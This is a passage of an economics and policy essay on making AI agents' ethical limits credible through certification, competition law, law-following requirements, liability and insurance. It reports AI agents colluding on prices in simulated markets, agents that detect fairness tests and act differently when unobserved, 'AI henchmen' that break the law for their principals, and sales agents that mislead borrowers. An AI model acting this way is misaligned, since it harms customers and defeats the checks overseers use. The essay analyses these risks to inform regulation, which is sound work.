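Moral preferences can also survive unseen if similar people tend to meet. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) describe people who partly consider what would happen if others acted as they do. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from doing x when the other person does y. Such a person maximises:

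(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

In Alger and Weibull's model, a person's κ runs from 0, for someone purely selfish, to 1, for someone who always considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They prove that evolution favours a κ equal to the degree of assortative matching, σ. If σ is 0.6, a rare type meets its own kind 60 percent of the time.

The prisoner's dilemma from Ao and Wu's model shows why. Cooperators who meet each other earn 3. Defectors earn 1 when they meet each other and 5 when they meet a cooperator. If a few people who always defect appear and σ is 0.6, they average 2.6 and do worse than the cooperators. If σ is 0.4, they average 3.4 and spread. When everyone must either always cooperate or always defect, cooperation survives if σ is more than one half.

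Business partners could create such matching by refusing to deal with known cheats, but they would need to see at least past conduct. Matching is harder between lenders and applicants, because an applicant may need a loan only once or twice in a lifetime.

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu tried to measure κ in OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, by having it play trust games and similar games across 50 sessions. Its estimated κ was close to zero, compared with 0.10 for people. It still cooperated a lot, apparently because it strongly tended to avoid earning more than the other player. Its choices barely changed when the payoffs did.

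Prompts that asked the model to reason morally changed its average behaviour only modestly. Training it on a few hundred examples of Alger and Weibull's preferences had a much larger effect. When told not to undermine profits in a simulated market, pairs of the original models drifted towards the monopoly price and sometimes above it. The morally trained version resisted stable collusion. Training may therefore be a stronger commitment than an instruction, but customers still need a way to tell which version they are dealing with.

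### Making an AI's constraints credible

Shoppers can judge a coffee's price before they buy it and its taste afterwards, but may never learn how the farmer was treated. Economists call a quality like this a credence attribute. Hainmueller and colleagues explain that firms struggle to make believable claims about such qualities, because competitors can make the same claims without paying to provide the quality. The honesty of a loan pitch can be a credence attribute too, if the borrower never learns what a different pitch would have revealed.

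A lender could publish its agent's instructions, but it could also edit them the next day, so intent alignment alone does little to win customers' trust. A limit that only the developer can change is more believable, especially if the developer would lose many other customers by relaxing it for one lender.

Some developers publish the principles they train their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Customers and journalists can compare these documents with what the models do, so a developer that publishes one is more likely to be caught breaking a promise. But Chen and colleagues point out that published principles don't show how a model weighs them against profit when the two conflict. They also don't show what a lender has added to the agent's instructions.

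Testing by an independent certifier could provide some of that information. Suppose only 40 percent of lenders have honest agents, so applicants avoid all lenders. A certifier then tests every agent and passes all the honest ones and one in five of the dishonest ones. About 77 percent of certified agents are honest, which is enough for applicants to trust them. Honest lenders earn $500 from each applicant. Dishonest lenders earn $560 if they pass, but only a fifth of them do, so they average $112. As long as the test costs honest lenders less than this $388 difference, selection favours them. If more than a third of dishonest agents passed, applicants would avoid certified lenders too.

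Firms would have good reason to train agents to pass fairness tests. Chen and colleagues consider an agent that recognises standard economic games and plays them fairly, but acts differently elsewhere. They suggest varying the payoffs, wording and setting so widely that a firm cannot prepare for each test. They would also be suspicious of an agent that plays just as fairly whatever the payoffs are. They compare an agent's hidden ability to detect tests to the "defeat devices" that some carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests.

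A certificate also has to cover the agent that customers deal with. Under Chen and colleagues' proposal, it would apply to a particular model, set of instructions, tools and type of work, and a change to any of them would require a new test or end the certificate. A lender that tries 50 sales scripts a week would need constant retesting. It could instead certify a fixed set of limits on every script, and the company that hosts the model could confirm that the limits are still in place.

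Fair Trade certifiers face a similar problem and handle it by inspecting producers, examining contracts and tracking goods through the supply chain. The equivalent for an AI agent would include auditing a random sample of real conversations. Auditors would also have to check what the lender sells through brokers, since a certificate for the lender's own agent doesn't cover the brokers' agents.

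## Regulation that binds competitors alike

A law that makes every lender explain the total interest helps honest lenders even if applicants never compare lenders' honesty, whereas a certificate helps them only if applicants look for it. In the earlier example, a lender that disclosed the interest while its rivals hid it had to cut its fee by $60 to keep its customers. If all lenders disclose it, none of them needs to offer that discount. Lenders may sell fewer long loans in total, but the honest ones no longer lose customers to the others by disclosing the interest.

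The rule has to cover the conduct that earns the money. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 already requires American lenders to state a loan's total finance charge in writing before the borrower signs. An agent can obey it and still talk only about the monthly payment until it makes that disclosure.

### How large a penalty has to be

Firms that care only about money obey a rule when breaking it doesn't pay. If G is the gain from a violation, p the chance of a penalty and F its size, the condition is:

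p × F ≥ G

If a violation earns $5 million and has a 10 percent chance of being punished, the fine must be at least $50 million to cancel the expected gain. With a fine of $30 million, the expected penalty is $3 million, so violators are on average $2 million ahead of firms that obey.

A penalty too small to deter violations still reduces an honest lender's competitive disadvantage. But if nobody enforces the law, a lender that obeys it is at the same disadvantage as one that acts ethically by choice.

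Legal limits on fines can make it impossible for the expected fine to match the gain from breaking the law. The European Union caps fines for price-fixing at 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. A company with $400 million in turnover would pay at most $40 million, so the expected fine would be less than a $5 million gain unless the chance of punishment was at least 12.5 percent. Bryant and Eckard estimated in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (1991) that American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of catching a conspiracy in a given year.

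### Price-fixing without an agreement

Competition law is the main body of law that already applies to AI agents that fix prices. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Using software is no defence. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department told a court that hotels cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust law (Jain and Kiran, 2025, *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*). Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company is responsible for what its pricing algorithm does, just as it is for what an employee does.

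If agents email one another to propose a minimum price, as some did in the vending machine simulations, investigators have something that looks like an agreement. Intent is harder to prove, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense.

The larger gap is tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high just by watching and responding to one another. In the earlier example of three vending machines, each earns $65 a week at the high price, while one that undercuts the others earns $192 for a week and then $10 a week once they respond. If an agent values each week's profit at δ times the previous week's, keeping the price high pays when:

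δ ≥ (192 − 65) / (192 − 10) ≈ 0.70

Almost any business values next week's profit at more than 70 percent of this week's, so the high price can last without any communication between competitors. With ten machines sharing the same customers, a business has to value next week's profit at 91 percent or more of this week's (δ ≥ 0.91) for the high price to last, because each machine earns less from the high price and has more to gain by undercutting. Slower responses by rivals would also make undercutting more attractive.

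Competition law generally leaves tacit collusion alone, because the firms have made no agreement. A court can hardly order firms to ignore each other's prices, though it can order them to stop meeting. Where there is no chance of a penalty, larger fines cannot deter the conduct. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult and unstable, which may not be true of AI agents. It proposes requiring certification before agents make market decisions.

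A 2024 study of German petrol stations, cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), supports the concern. Margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Jain and Kiran had two agents running on Google's Gemini decide how much of two products to make. Agents told to be efficient split the market within two rounds, taking one product each, while agents told to dominate their competitor had only partly specialised after five rounds. However, the experiment lasted only ten rounds, and Jain and Kiran give no price figures, so it shows specialisation more clearly than harm to customers.

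Collusion may be harder in real markets than in these examples. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) explains that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because less patient agents have more reason to undercut the others.

Recent American cases and laws mostly concern shared software. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's program let landlords share sensitive data and align their rents. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' recent non-public data to recommend rents, without admitting wrongdoing. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing another firm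 into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. Neither provision clearly covers two firms whose separate AI agents learn to match each other's prices.

The EU Court of Justice held in *Eturas* (2016) that travel agencies could be liable if they knew their shared booking system had capped discounts and did nothing to distance themselves. Liability still required some communication. Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to order changes in a market where competition has seriously and persistently failed, even if no firm broke the law. Such an order could end tacit collusion, but it comes after a long inquiry and doesn't penalize the firms for past profits.

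### AI law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law written specifically for AI. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the Act's most demanding duties. The table combines dates from that regulation, the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, including harmful manipulation and deception | February 2025 |
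| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027, delayed from August 2026 |
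| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, delayed from August 2027 |

A lender in Europe must tell applicants that they are talking to an AI, but the high-risk rules for AI that scores their credit do not take effect for another year. The ban on manipulation already applies. It covers only manipulation that involves significant harm, and it is unclear whether $2,100 of unmentioned interest would qualify.

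In the United States, the main state laws on the most capable models are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027. Both make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, that deters only violations worth $100,000 or less, very little to a company that sells billions of dollars' worth of AI. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs.

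Congress has three main proposals before it, none of which is law:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and Trahan revised in November, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
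- The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Under a licence like the one in the MONITOR Act, a careful developer could wait for approval without an American rival releasing an unsafe model first. This would address the problem that Anthropic gave as a reason for weakening its own pledge. But the bills are mainly about dangerous models, so consumer law would still determine whether a lender's agent may mislead an applicant.

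### Moving away from strict rules, and exporting them

A rule removes the competitive disadvantage of acting ethically only among the firms it covers. If one country forbids something profitable, firms may move the work abroad, and governments may weaken their rules to keep them. Strict rules can also spread, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect". Companies that want to sell in the EU's large market have to follow its rules there, and they may follow them everywhere if making one version of a product is cheaper than making two.

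A developer can't avoid the AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the law covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. A lender must likewise follow the law where its borrowers live. Work without local customers, such as training a model, is easier to move.

A developer will tend to apply European rules worldwide when doing so costs less than maintaining a separate European model. Suppose a separate model would cost $50 million a year. The developer will sell one model with a European limit if applying that limit worldwide would lose it $30 million in sales elsewhere, but will sell two models if the loss would be $200 million. The Brussels effect is therefore strongest for inexpensive constraints, which competition was least likely to erode anyway. It may be especially weak for instructions to AI agents, because a lender can give its agent different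 instructions for each country at almost no cost.

Governments may respond to competitive pressure too. The EU's regulation attributes the delay of the high-risk duties to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that talk of protecting Europe's competitiveness surrounded the change, but considers the reform mostly cosmetic. The same regulation also added a ban, so the delay is weak evidence of a race to the bottom. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the American federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI, yet there are signs of a consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks. Publishing a framework is one of the less expensive requirements a law can impose on developers.

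### Compliance costs and small firms

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that the AI Act will add €23,850 to €40,400 in compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. At the upper figure, a lender that makes 100,000 loans a year with one system pays about €0.40 per loan in the first year, and one that makes 200 loans pays €202. The rule could drive the smaller lender out of business even if that lender was the more honest of the two. Regulation that removes selection against ethical firms can therefore introduce selection in favour of large ones.

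Legislators often protect small firms with lighter duties and lower fines, but this weakens deterrence. The AI Act's maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A broker with €20 million in turnover therefore risks at most €1.4 million. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the expected fine is at most €140,000, which is too low to deter violations that would earn the broker more. A large lender could leave misleading pitches to such brokers unless the law also held it responsible for what they said.

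Exempting small AI developers creates a similar gap. A House draft called the Great American AI Act would cover only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A small company with a capable model could then offer services that the law prohibits its larger rivals from offering.

### Who pays for weak rules

Firms that profit from weak rules have more reason to lobby than the people those rules harm. If a disclosure law would save 10 million borrowers $100 each and cost ten lenders $50 million each, borrowers would gain $1 billion in total and lenders would lose $500 million. But each lender could spend millions fighting the law, while hardly any borrower would spend an hour supporting it.

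In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that set out to discourage AI regulation. The fund was expected to dominate the 2026 elections but did not. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it received no new donations in the third quarter and that funds favouring AI safety had become a major force.

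Constrained firms have their own reason to lobby for regulation, because a rule that also binds their rivals removes their disadvantage. They may still prefer a rule that requires little of them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. That is one journalist's reading of a leaked draft, but it shows why a company's general support for regulation is little evidence of which rules it wants.

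### Agents built to obey the law

Penalties deter a principal only if it might be caught. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves their principals and the risk is worth taking. In effect, a henchman checks whether the expected penalty, p × F, is smaller than the gain, G, whereas a law-following agent refuses even when p, the chance of being caught, is zero.

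The agent would interpret laws as a person does, so programmers would not have to translate them into code. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Fines and lawsuits would discourage people from making or using henchmen. Anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes setting would first have to show that it follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider technical measures to keep henchmen off large computing systems.

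O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for AI henchmen by default, so a voluntary version of their proposal would face the same competition as any other ethical constraint. Requiring every agent to follow the law would remove that disadvantage. It would also make leakage harder, since a manager whose agent refused an illegal task would find that other agents refused too. But they make their strongest case for government work, where legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. They are unsure when the requirement would be justified elsewhere, so it might not cover a lender at all. They are also unsure which laws should count, though they give priority to core parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and fraud.

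A law-following agent may be difficult to build. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical constraints as well as the legal theory. In the tests with performance targets, many agents broke explicit rules and could later recognise that they had done so, and laws are usually less explicit than those rules.

An agent that followed the law perfectly could still do a good deal of harm. It could steer an applicant towards a six-year loan as long as the paperwork stated the interest, or sell a fully explained loan to someone who will probably default. It could keep prices high by tacit collusion. In the Pentagon dispute, the government demanded "any lawful use" and Anthropic's two remaining limits were stricter than that, so an agent that checked only for legality would not have kept to them. A state that wanted its agents to do something illegal could also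 change the law to allow it.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratically made law is a more legitimate standard for AI than a developer's own values. That is a good reason to make law the minimum for every agent. Competition would still put pressure on any principal that asked its agent to do more than the law requires, and an agent that knew the law thoroughly might be very good at finding profitable conduct that is only just legal.

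## Liability and insurance as a price on unethical deployment

Liability lets people harmed by an AI claim compensation themselves, without waiting for a regulator to find and punish a violation. A firm that expects such claims has to count harm to others among its own costs.

Suppose a borrower can recover the $2,100 in court if the lender hid the extra interest. Hiding it earns the lender $60 per loan, so it loses money if more than one in 35 misled borrowers sues and wins. If only one in 50 does, the lender expects to pay $42 per loan and still gains $18.

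Courts could offset the chance that an injurer escapes detection by awarding more than the loss, just as a larger fine can offset a low chance of punishment. But raising the award makes no difference to a firm that already can't pay for the loss. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize economists for using the same terms for injurers who escape detection and injurers who cannot pay, and propose separating the two.

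### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed firms that cannot pay the full judgment against them. A firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because it loses everything either way. It therefore engages in too many risky activities and takes too little care.

Suppose an AI deployment earns $1 million a year and carries a 2 percent yearly chance of causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year, so the deployment does more damage than it is worth. Whether a firm goes ahead depends on what it owns:

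| | Expected yearly cost of the harm | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with $20 million, uninsured | $0.4 million | +$0.6 million |
| Firm with $200 million, uninsured | $2 million | −$1 million |
| Either firm, with compulsory full cover | $2 million premium | −$1 million |

Without insurance, any firm with less than $50 million deploys the AI. Liability alone can therefore favour the wrong competitors, since it drives wealthy firms out of dangerous work and leaves it to firms with little to lose. A wealthy firm can also move the work into a subsidiary with hardly any assets. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that attempts to evade liability increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

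The smaller firm won't buy full cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of its $2 million premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. A legal requirement to insure solves this by making the firm pay for the whole expected harm in advance.

Some evidence suggests that this works. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas insurance requirement for oil and gas producers. Small producers' environmental record improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, so in that case the requirement made selection favour more careful firms.

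The law could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that financial requirements can keep out firms that ought to operate. If a careful firm with $20 million in assets has only a 0.1 percent chance of causing the $100 million harm, it could insure for $100,000 a year and still make $900,000, but a rule requiring $100 million in assets would shut it out.

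Neither approach helps much with harm too large for any insurer. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages for such risks. Courts could impose them after a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster, while the company still has money to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian policy group that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause, because a firm that owes nothing for harming others has no liability to insure.

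### Safeguards that an insurer can verify

Liability can also change how a firm uses its AI. Suppose a limit on the AI costs $350,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100 million harm from 2 to 0.5 percent. The limit prevents $1.5 million in expected harm a year. But the firm with $20 million can't pay more than that in damages, so the limit saves it only $300,000 a year, and the firm doesn't adopt it.

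The firm might adopt the limit under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took too little care. If courts accept the limit as sufficient care, adopting it frees the firm from liability and saves the full $400,000 it expected to pay. Shavell finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence for this reason.

Compulsory insurance also works, provided the insurer can verify the limit. The insurer could then cut the premium from $2 million to $500,000. The firm would pay $850,000 for the premium and the limit together, and would deploy the AI with the limit in place.

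Compulsory cover can make the AI more dangerous if the insurer can't verify the limit. Suppose a firm has $50 million and a deployment that earns $3 million a year. Without insurance, it adopts the limit, which saves it $750,000 in expected payments. Once it has to buy full cover at a flat $2 million, the limit saves it nothing, so it drops the limit and the chance of harm rises from 0.5 to 2 percent. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently for fear of moral hazard.

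Insurers have several ways to reduce moral hazard:

- They can base the premium on each firm's expected claims.
- They can set a deductible, the part of a loss that the firm pays itself. In this example it would have to exceed $23 million to make the limit worth keeping.
- They can exclude some kinds of loss.
- They can make cover conditional on safeguards and refuse to pay if the firm drops them. This punishes the firm, but its victims can then collect only what the firm owns.

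To charge an honest lender less, an insurer would need much the same information as a certifier, including the agent's current instructions, a sample of real conversations and a list of the lender's brokers. It would also need to know about any changes made after the policy starts.

Insurers collect little data on AI use and can't always tell whether a client uses AI at all, according to a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

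This ignorance puts honest firms at a disadvantage. Suppose two lenders each make 10,000 loans a year, and one of them earns an extra $600,000 by hiding interest. Its misconduct leads to $500,000 in claims, compared with $100,000 for the honest lender:

| | Dishonest lender's yearly advantage |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $200,000 |
| Both pay the same $300,000 premium | $600,000 |
| Each pays a premium equal to its own expected claims | $200,000 |

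If insurers charge every lender the same premium, the honest lender pays for part of its rival's misconduct. Premiums that accurately reflect each lender's risk only restore the incentive that liability would have created without insurance. They add to that incentive only when a firm couldn't have paid its own claims.

### AI insurance in late 2026

Many insurers are responding to their lack of information by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers and belongs to the data company Verisk, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

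| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or completed work |

According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the definition of generative AI in form CG 40 47 includes any machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A lender's AI sales agent would qualify. But such forms modify general liability policies, which mostly don't cover a customer's purely financial loss. A misled borrower's claim is more likely to fall under professional liability cover.

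The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an exclusion for that kind of policy that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose coverage for a claim just because the plaintiff alleges that AI was used. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

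Nobody knows how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for one in 2026 and that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of requests. A filing only gives an insurer the option of adding an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, summarises a RAND study of the filings, which concluded that most insurers' policies neither include nor exclude AI losses. This leaves coverage to be argued after a claim.

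An insurance exclusion for AI misconduct gives a wealthy lender more reason to prevent that misconduct, because the lender must pay for the harm itself. A lender with few assets has no more reason than before, and its victims can no longer collect from the insurer.

Insurers are cautious partly because many firms use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 lenders, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. If all the lenders use one model and its failure affects them all at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of 100.

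Specialist insurers sell AI cover, within limits. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Munich Re has sold AI cover since 2018. It agrees with the client on a target, such as an error rate, and pays if the AI does worse. One of its policies covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself. Insurers can measure screening errors more easily than misleading omissions, so they would have to adapt this method to reward honest selling.

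Some insurers also set standards. Beazley asks about AI governance before it offers cover. AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that deals with issues including security, reliability and harmful output, and involves outside audits and repeated testing. A firm that meets such a standard could in principle pay less, but insurers need claims data to set discounts, and little exists. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February that general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks.

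Firms that deploy AI barely appear in the available data on lawsuits and incidents so far, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. RAND examined 249 lawsuits over generative AI and found that 60 percent concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Of 713 publicly reported incidents, 84 percent involved misinformation and deepfakes.

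The size of a typical loss is also unclear. Known losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed a passenger misled by its chatbot to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, lists large average losses, huge possible losses and insurers' lack of information among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. Its survey also found hints that the firms most interested in cover use AI heavily or have already had serious incidents. If so, an insurer that charges everyone the same will attract the riskiest clients.

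### Who has to pay

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI similarly cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, or that no one could have foreseen it.

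The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is therefore liable for harm from a defect even if it was not negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the borrower who overpays $2,100 cannot use it to recover a purely financial loss.

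A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault led an AI to cause harm. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Claims for financial loss therefore still depend mostly on national law.

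Contracts then determine which company bears the cost. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. A lender that pays $200,000 a year for an agent that causes a $5 million loss could recover at most 4 percent of the loss from the developer. Developers usually protect customers against intellectual property claims, but for other harms, most of the pressure to prevent them falls on the deployer, even when only the developer could have fixed the model.

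A deployer can try to pass on liability by hiring an independent contractor. American employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but usually not for those of contractors. A firm can still be liable, for example, if it chose the contractor carelessly or controlled how the contractor worked.

Suppose a broker with $1 million in assets uses its own AI to sell 10,000 misleading loans, each of which costs the borrower $2,100. The broker earns $250,000 in fees and the lender gains $350,000. If there is a 10 percent chance that the borrowers sue and win $21 million, the broker's expected loss is only $100,000, because it has only $1 million to lose, so both companies profit. If the lender has to pay the $20 million that the broker can't, its expected cost is $2 million and it no longer profits from the arrangement. Shavell recommends extending liability this way when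 the other party has assets and can control the party that causes the harm.

Liability can also extend to the supplier of the AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the company whose software screened applications for many employers. In 2024, a federal judge let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory prevails, AI developers could face such claims along with their customers.

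State attorneys general can sue on behalf of people who would never go to court alone. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general sued in October, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Although a company that promises nothing avoids this particular claim, such suits make it riskier to advertise an ethical constraint that doesn't work, which should help customers believe firms that advertise one.

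### Whether insurers make good regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers do much of what regulators and courts do. Insurers estimate harm, decide which precautions are worthwhile and investigate what went wrong. They can also reward good conduct with lower premiums. Car insurers, for example, fund an institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades.

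Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often regulate their clients badly. Some set premiums too low in order to win market share. Some encourage clients to complete checklists or hide information instead of preventing harm. An insurer might, for instance, prefer that a lender keep no record of its agent's conversations, since those records could help borrowers in court.

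Insurance against hacking offers some evidence both for and against using insurance to make AI deployment safer. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, which requires users to confirm a login in a second way. But Schwarcz and Wolff are sceptical that insurance will work for AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). In their account of the hacking market, which CSIS summarises, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and their security requirements stayed shallow.

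Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can easily check whether a client uses multi-factor authentication but not whether its staff are careful. Constraints on an AI differ in the same way. An insurer could verify that every loan conversation includes the total interest and make this a condition of cover, but it would find "sell honestly" much harder to enforce. A lender that disliked the checks could also look for an insurer that made fewer. Competition between insurers would then weaken the constraint much as competition between lenders does.

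In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. With no rival to undercut it, that insurer could insist on safeguards and pay for safety research that benefits all its members. Trout would also bar a developer from insuring only through a company it alone owns, since only the developer's own money would then be at risk. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

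Trout expects much less from insurance when the victims are the firm's own customers and the losses are small, because customers can punish a firm by leaving. Borrowers who never learn about the extra interest can't do that, so better insurance might help them. But they are unlikely to file the claims that would give an insurer a reason to act.

### Harm that leads to no claim

Insurance also has little effect on deliberate misconduct. Trout points out that insurers cover accidents, and a firm can't buy cover for harm it causes on purpose. An insurer may therefore help a lender whose honest agent sometimes misleads people by mistake. If the lender orders the agent to mislead people, the lender may face lawsuits, but no insurance premium will have discouraged it from giving the order.

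Liability also does not put a price on harm that the law allows, such as high prices from tacit collusion or a fully explained loan to someone who will probably default.

Liability is also a poor way to get firms to do work that benefits everyone. In an Institute for Law & AI blog post, a strong supporter of AI liability concedes that liability alone can't solve the shortage of safety research, because a company that shares its findings also helps its rivals. A developer can reduce the claims against it by making its own model safer, but it isn't liable for accidents elsewhere that its unpublished research would have prevented.

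Even illegal harm may produce no claims if each victim loses little. Suppose a lender's agent persuades 100,000 borrowers to accept a needless $15 fee. The lender gains $1.5 million, and hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $15. Many consumer contracts also forbid borrowers from suing together. A lender that has to pay for large, visible harms therefore has a reason to train its agent to look for ways to profit from small ones.
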